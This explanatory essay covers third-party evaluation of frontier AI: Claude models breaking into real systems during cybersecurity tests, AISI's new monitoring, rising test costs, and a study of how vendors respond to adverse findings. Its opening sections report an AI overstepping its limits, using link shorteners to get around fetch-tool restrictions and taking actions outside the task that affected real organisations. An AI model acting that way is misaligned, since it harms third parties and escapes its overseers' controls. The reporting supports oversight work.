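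- It used link-shortening services to get around limits on its tool for fetching web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency, judged the real-world impact minimal, and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. It withheld details to avoid exposing weaknesses in the affected systems, so outsiders largely have to trust its assessment of the impact.

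Outside evaluators had more serious trouble. AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a flag from a simulated network and, as it usually did for such tests, gave the model internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the task that affected real people and organisations. Inspect's safe default does not prevent this when an evaluator deliberately turns on internet access.

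In four other incidents, a configuration mistake connected Claude to the open internet, and it broke into real systems. The same outside company had built all four tests, and the instructions described a simulation without internet access. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the incidents. It found the fourth, which dated from January, only while gathering material for METR, because its search had missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a later search of about 481 million transcripts. An automated first pass picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and that review found no further cases as serious as the four.

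AISI paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests in August. By October 1 it had tightened its controls on internet access, begun monitoring tests as they ran, and reconsidered the design of its tests and their environments. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that most testing could then resume. These are sensible precautions, and it's a little surprising that a leading evaluator adopted real-time monitoring only after an incident. Together with the Hugging Face break-in, which also began during a test, this suggests that safe operation is a less mature skill than running a harness.

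The bank faces a more ordinary danger. If its test assistant can send email or open web pages, the engineer should allow it to reach only a short list of internal addresses, and someone should watch the first few runs.

### Harder tests cost more

Evaluators also have to replace tests faster than before, because the tests keep becoming too easy for new models. In Axios's *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, Amin Karbasi, Cisco's chief AI scientist, says that if every model scores 95% on a benchmark, vendors may be training on it. Cisco wrote a new internal test for its own security models because it found no existing test good enough.

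A client of the evaluation company EquiStamp wanted a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious flaws that nobody had made public. Chris Canal, who runs EquiStamp, said the company would have to buy the flaws on the market for exploits, where each costs $50,000 to $100,000 and rival bidders include the Russian and North Korean governments. Twenty flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million before anybody ran the test, and the benchmark's owner would then have 20 ways to break into other people's software. One AI company told Canal that its model could instead look for new flaws on the open internet, which is close to what went wrong in the incidents above.

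Some evaluators told Axios that they now get days with a model, down from weeks. Several teams may also have to share one connection with a usage cap, so they run out of queries before finishing a large test. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, blames both problems on evaluators' dependence on access that vendors grant voluntarily.

These are the evaluators' own accounts, and people who sell or carry out testing have some interest in saying it needs more money. But the pattern is plausible, because useful tests have to get harder as models become more capable. A customer's testing costs rise more slowly. The bank's rules about lost cards, for example, will be nearly as good a test next year as they are now.

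### What happened to 179 findings

The best evidence on what happens after an evaluator gets past these obstacles and finds a serious fault comes from *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026), by Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh, Max Kamachee and Jonas Raedler. The paper is from the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard.

The researchers collected 449 reports on frontier models, published between March 2023 and August 2026 by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings, but many were neutral or favourable, or named no particular model. The researchers kept 211 that were adverse, were based on tests, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and might be a credible safety hazard under the developers' own published safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met the researchers' preset criteria for significant risk.

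The researchers then looked for a company response to each finding. They counted a response only if it was a specific mitigation in proportion to the risk, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company also had to have documented it publicly and linked it explicitly to the finding. The researchers found such a response for 25 of the 179 findings and none for the other 154 (86.0%).

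Governments did little more. Of the 211 adverse findings, 40 were reflected in policy in some documented way, but only one case involved binding action.

The 86% is the share of faults for which the public has no specific evidence of a fix, not the share that vendors ignored. A vendor that reads a report and retrains its model but never mentions the report counts as not having responded. Vendors have some good reasons to keep quiet, since a detailed account of a new safeguard can help people get around it. They also have some worse ones, such as the legal risk of admitting a fault.

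Nobody outside the companies knows how many quiet fixes there are, but the totals are easy to work out for different guesses.

| Share of the 154 that vendors fixed quietly | Findings with a fix, out of 179 |
|---|---|
| None | 25 (14%) |
| A third | 76 (42%) |
| Half | 102 (57%) |
| Nine in ten | 164 (92%) |

Vendors can be dealing with nearly all significant findings only if they fix about nine out of ten of the unexplained cases without taking credit. That seems unlikely for companies that publish long system cards and are keen to look responsible. It is easier to believe that they fix a third or a half of those cases without taking credit.

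The sample could mislead in other ways. It contains only published findings, so it may miss the cases in which outside testing works best, where an evaluator reports a fault privately and the vendor fixes it before launch. Some findings presumably also concern models that the vendor was about to replace anyway. On the other hand, the 25 documented responses may not all be successful repairs, because announcing a safeguard doesn't prove that it works.

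The selection also relies on the vendors' own frameworks, which vary in quality. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades AI companies, criticises their frameworks for sometimes lacking thresholds, independent audits or clear authority to make decisions. Deciding whether a finding crosses a threshold takes more judgement when the company hasn't defined one.

Anthropic's response to the AISI incident shows how the coding rule works. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, August 31, 2026) names the incidents and describes better containment, better monitoring and new practices for outside evaluators. That looks like a specific, attributed response. The company's later analysis of the transcripts would not count on its own, because explaining a fault doesn't mitigate it. Two careful coders could still disagree about whether the response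 was proportionate. The August changes mostly stop a model from reaching the internet during a test, but Anthropic also blames two faults in the model itself, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, for which it offered early research.

Part of the problem may be that reports don't reach the right people. *FLARE-AI* (2026) surveys 12 systems for reporting flaws in AI and finds that they don't work together. It offers a form that can send one report to several developers and registries, so a researcher who finds an attack that works on four vendors' models doesn't have to fill in four forms. This would help independent researchers more than organisations such as AISI, which already know whom to contact.

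Casper and colleagues compare AI evaluation with oversight of food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and conclude that formal procedures for response, verification and follow-up would make vendors react more consistently. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) sketches one such procedure. The company would document what it did and why, and send this to the evaluator and an oversight body. The evaluator would then retest and check whether the fix had broken anything else. The public would get a structured statement of what the evaluation covered, its overall result and its limits. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends detailed public reports at least every quarter, with a guarantee that the vendor can't block them.

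The retest is the most valuable part. It is also an ordinary step, one the bank should take after repairing its lookup tool. If each of the 25 documented responses had included a retest by the original evaluator, outsiders would know how many of the repairs worked.

### Who has to prove what

Gabriel Alfour thinks the whole arrangement is a mistake. In the summary by Torchbearer Community, a group Alfour co-founded, even a perfectly trustworthy warning matters only if somebody has to act on it, and no meaningful regulation yet stops or constrains a model because of its test results. Alfour also argues that, because leading researchers warned in 2023 that AI might cause human extinction, vendors should have to show that their work is safe before continuing. Outside evaluation instead lets them continue until an outsider shows that a particular model is dangerous.

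The burden of proof matters most when a test is inconclusive, as many are. An evaluator with three days and limited access to a model may find nothing alarming. If the public has to prove the model is dangerous, the vendor releases it. If the vendor has to prove the model is safe, the release waits, because such a limited test is weak evidence of safety. The bank already applies the second rule to its support assistant, which stays offline until it meets the standard. It would be odd to be less strict about a model that might help someone make a weapon.

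The figures from Casper and colleagues support the first half of Alfour's case fairly well, since one binding action in 211 adverse findings is close to none. AISI is not trying to change this by itself. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says it is not seeking to mandate requirements for developers, only to contribute to industry-wide standards, though an institute can't pass laws anyway.

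"No meaningful regulation" is too strong, however. The EU's AI Act makes vendors evaluate their most capable models, and the European Commission can demand access and impose fines. Moving the burden of proof to vendors would also still require evaluations. American drug companies have to prove that a drug is safe and effective before they sell it, and they do so with trials that people had to learn how to run. Similarly, a legislator who wants vendors to prove that a model won't deceive its users needs a test for deception that people trust, and evaluators are the people working on one.

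A strict version of the rule would also be impossible to meet, because no number of clean tests can prove that the failure rate is zero. Alfour, who wants superintelligent AI banned, might accept that. Anyone who wants some models on the market has to say how much evidence is enough, and would need the evaluators' measurements to do so.

Alfour also claims that evaluation has drawn money and talent away from campaigning for regulation. That could be true, but nobody has measured it, and Alfour advises ControlAI, a campaign group that competes for the same donors. Evaluation could just as plausibly help bring about regulation, since lawmakers find it easier to require a test that already exists. If a law barred vendors from releasing a model until an outside team had retested every significant fault, today's evaluators could run much the same tests, and an inconclusive result would delay the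 launch.
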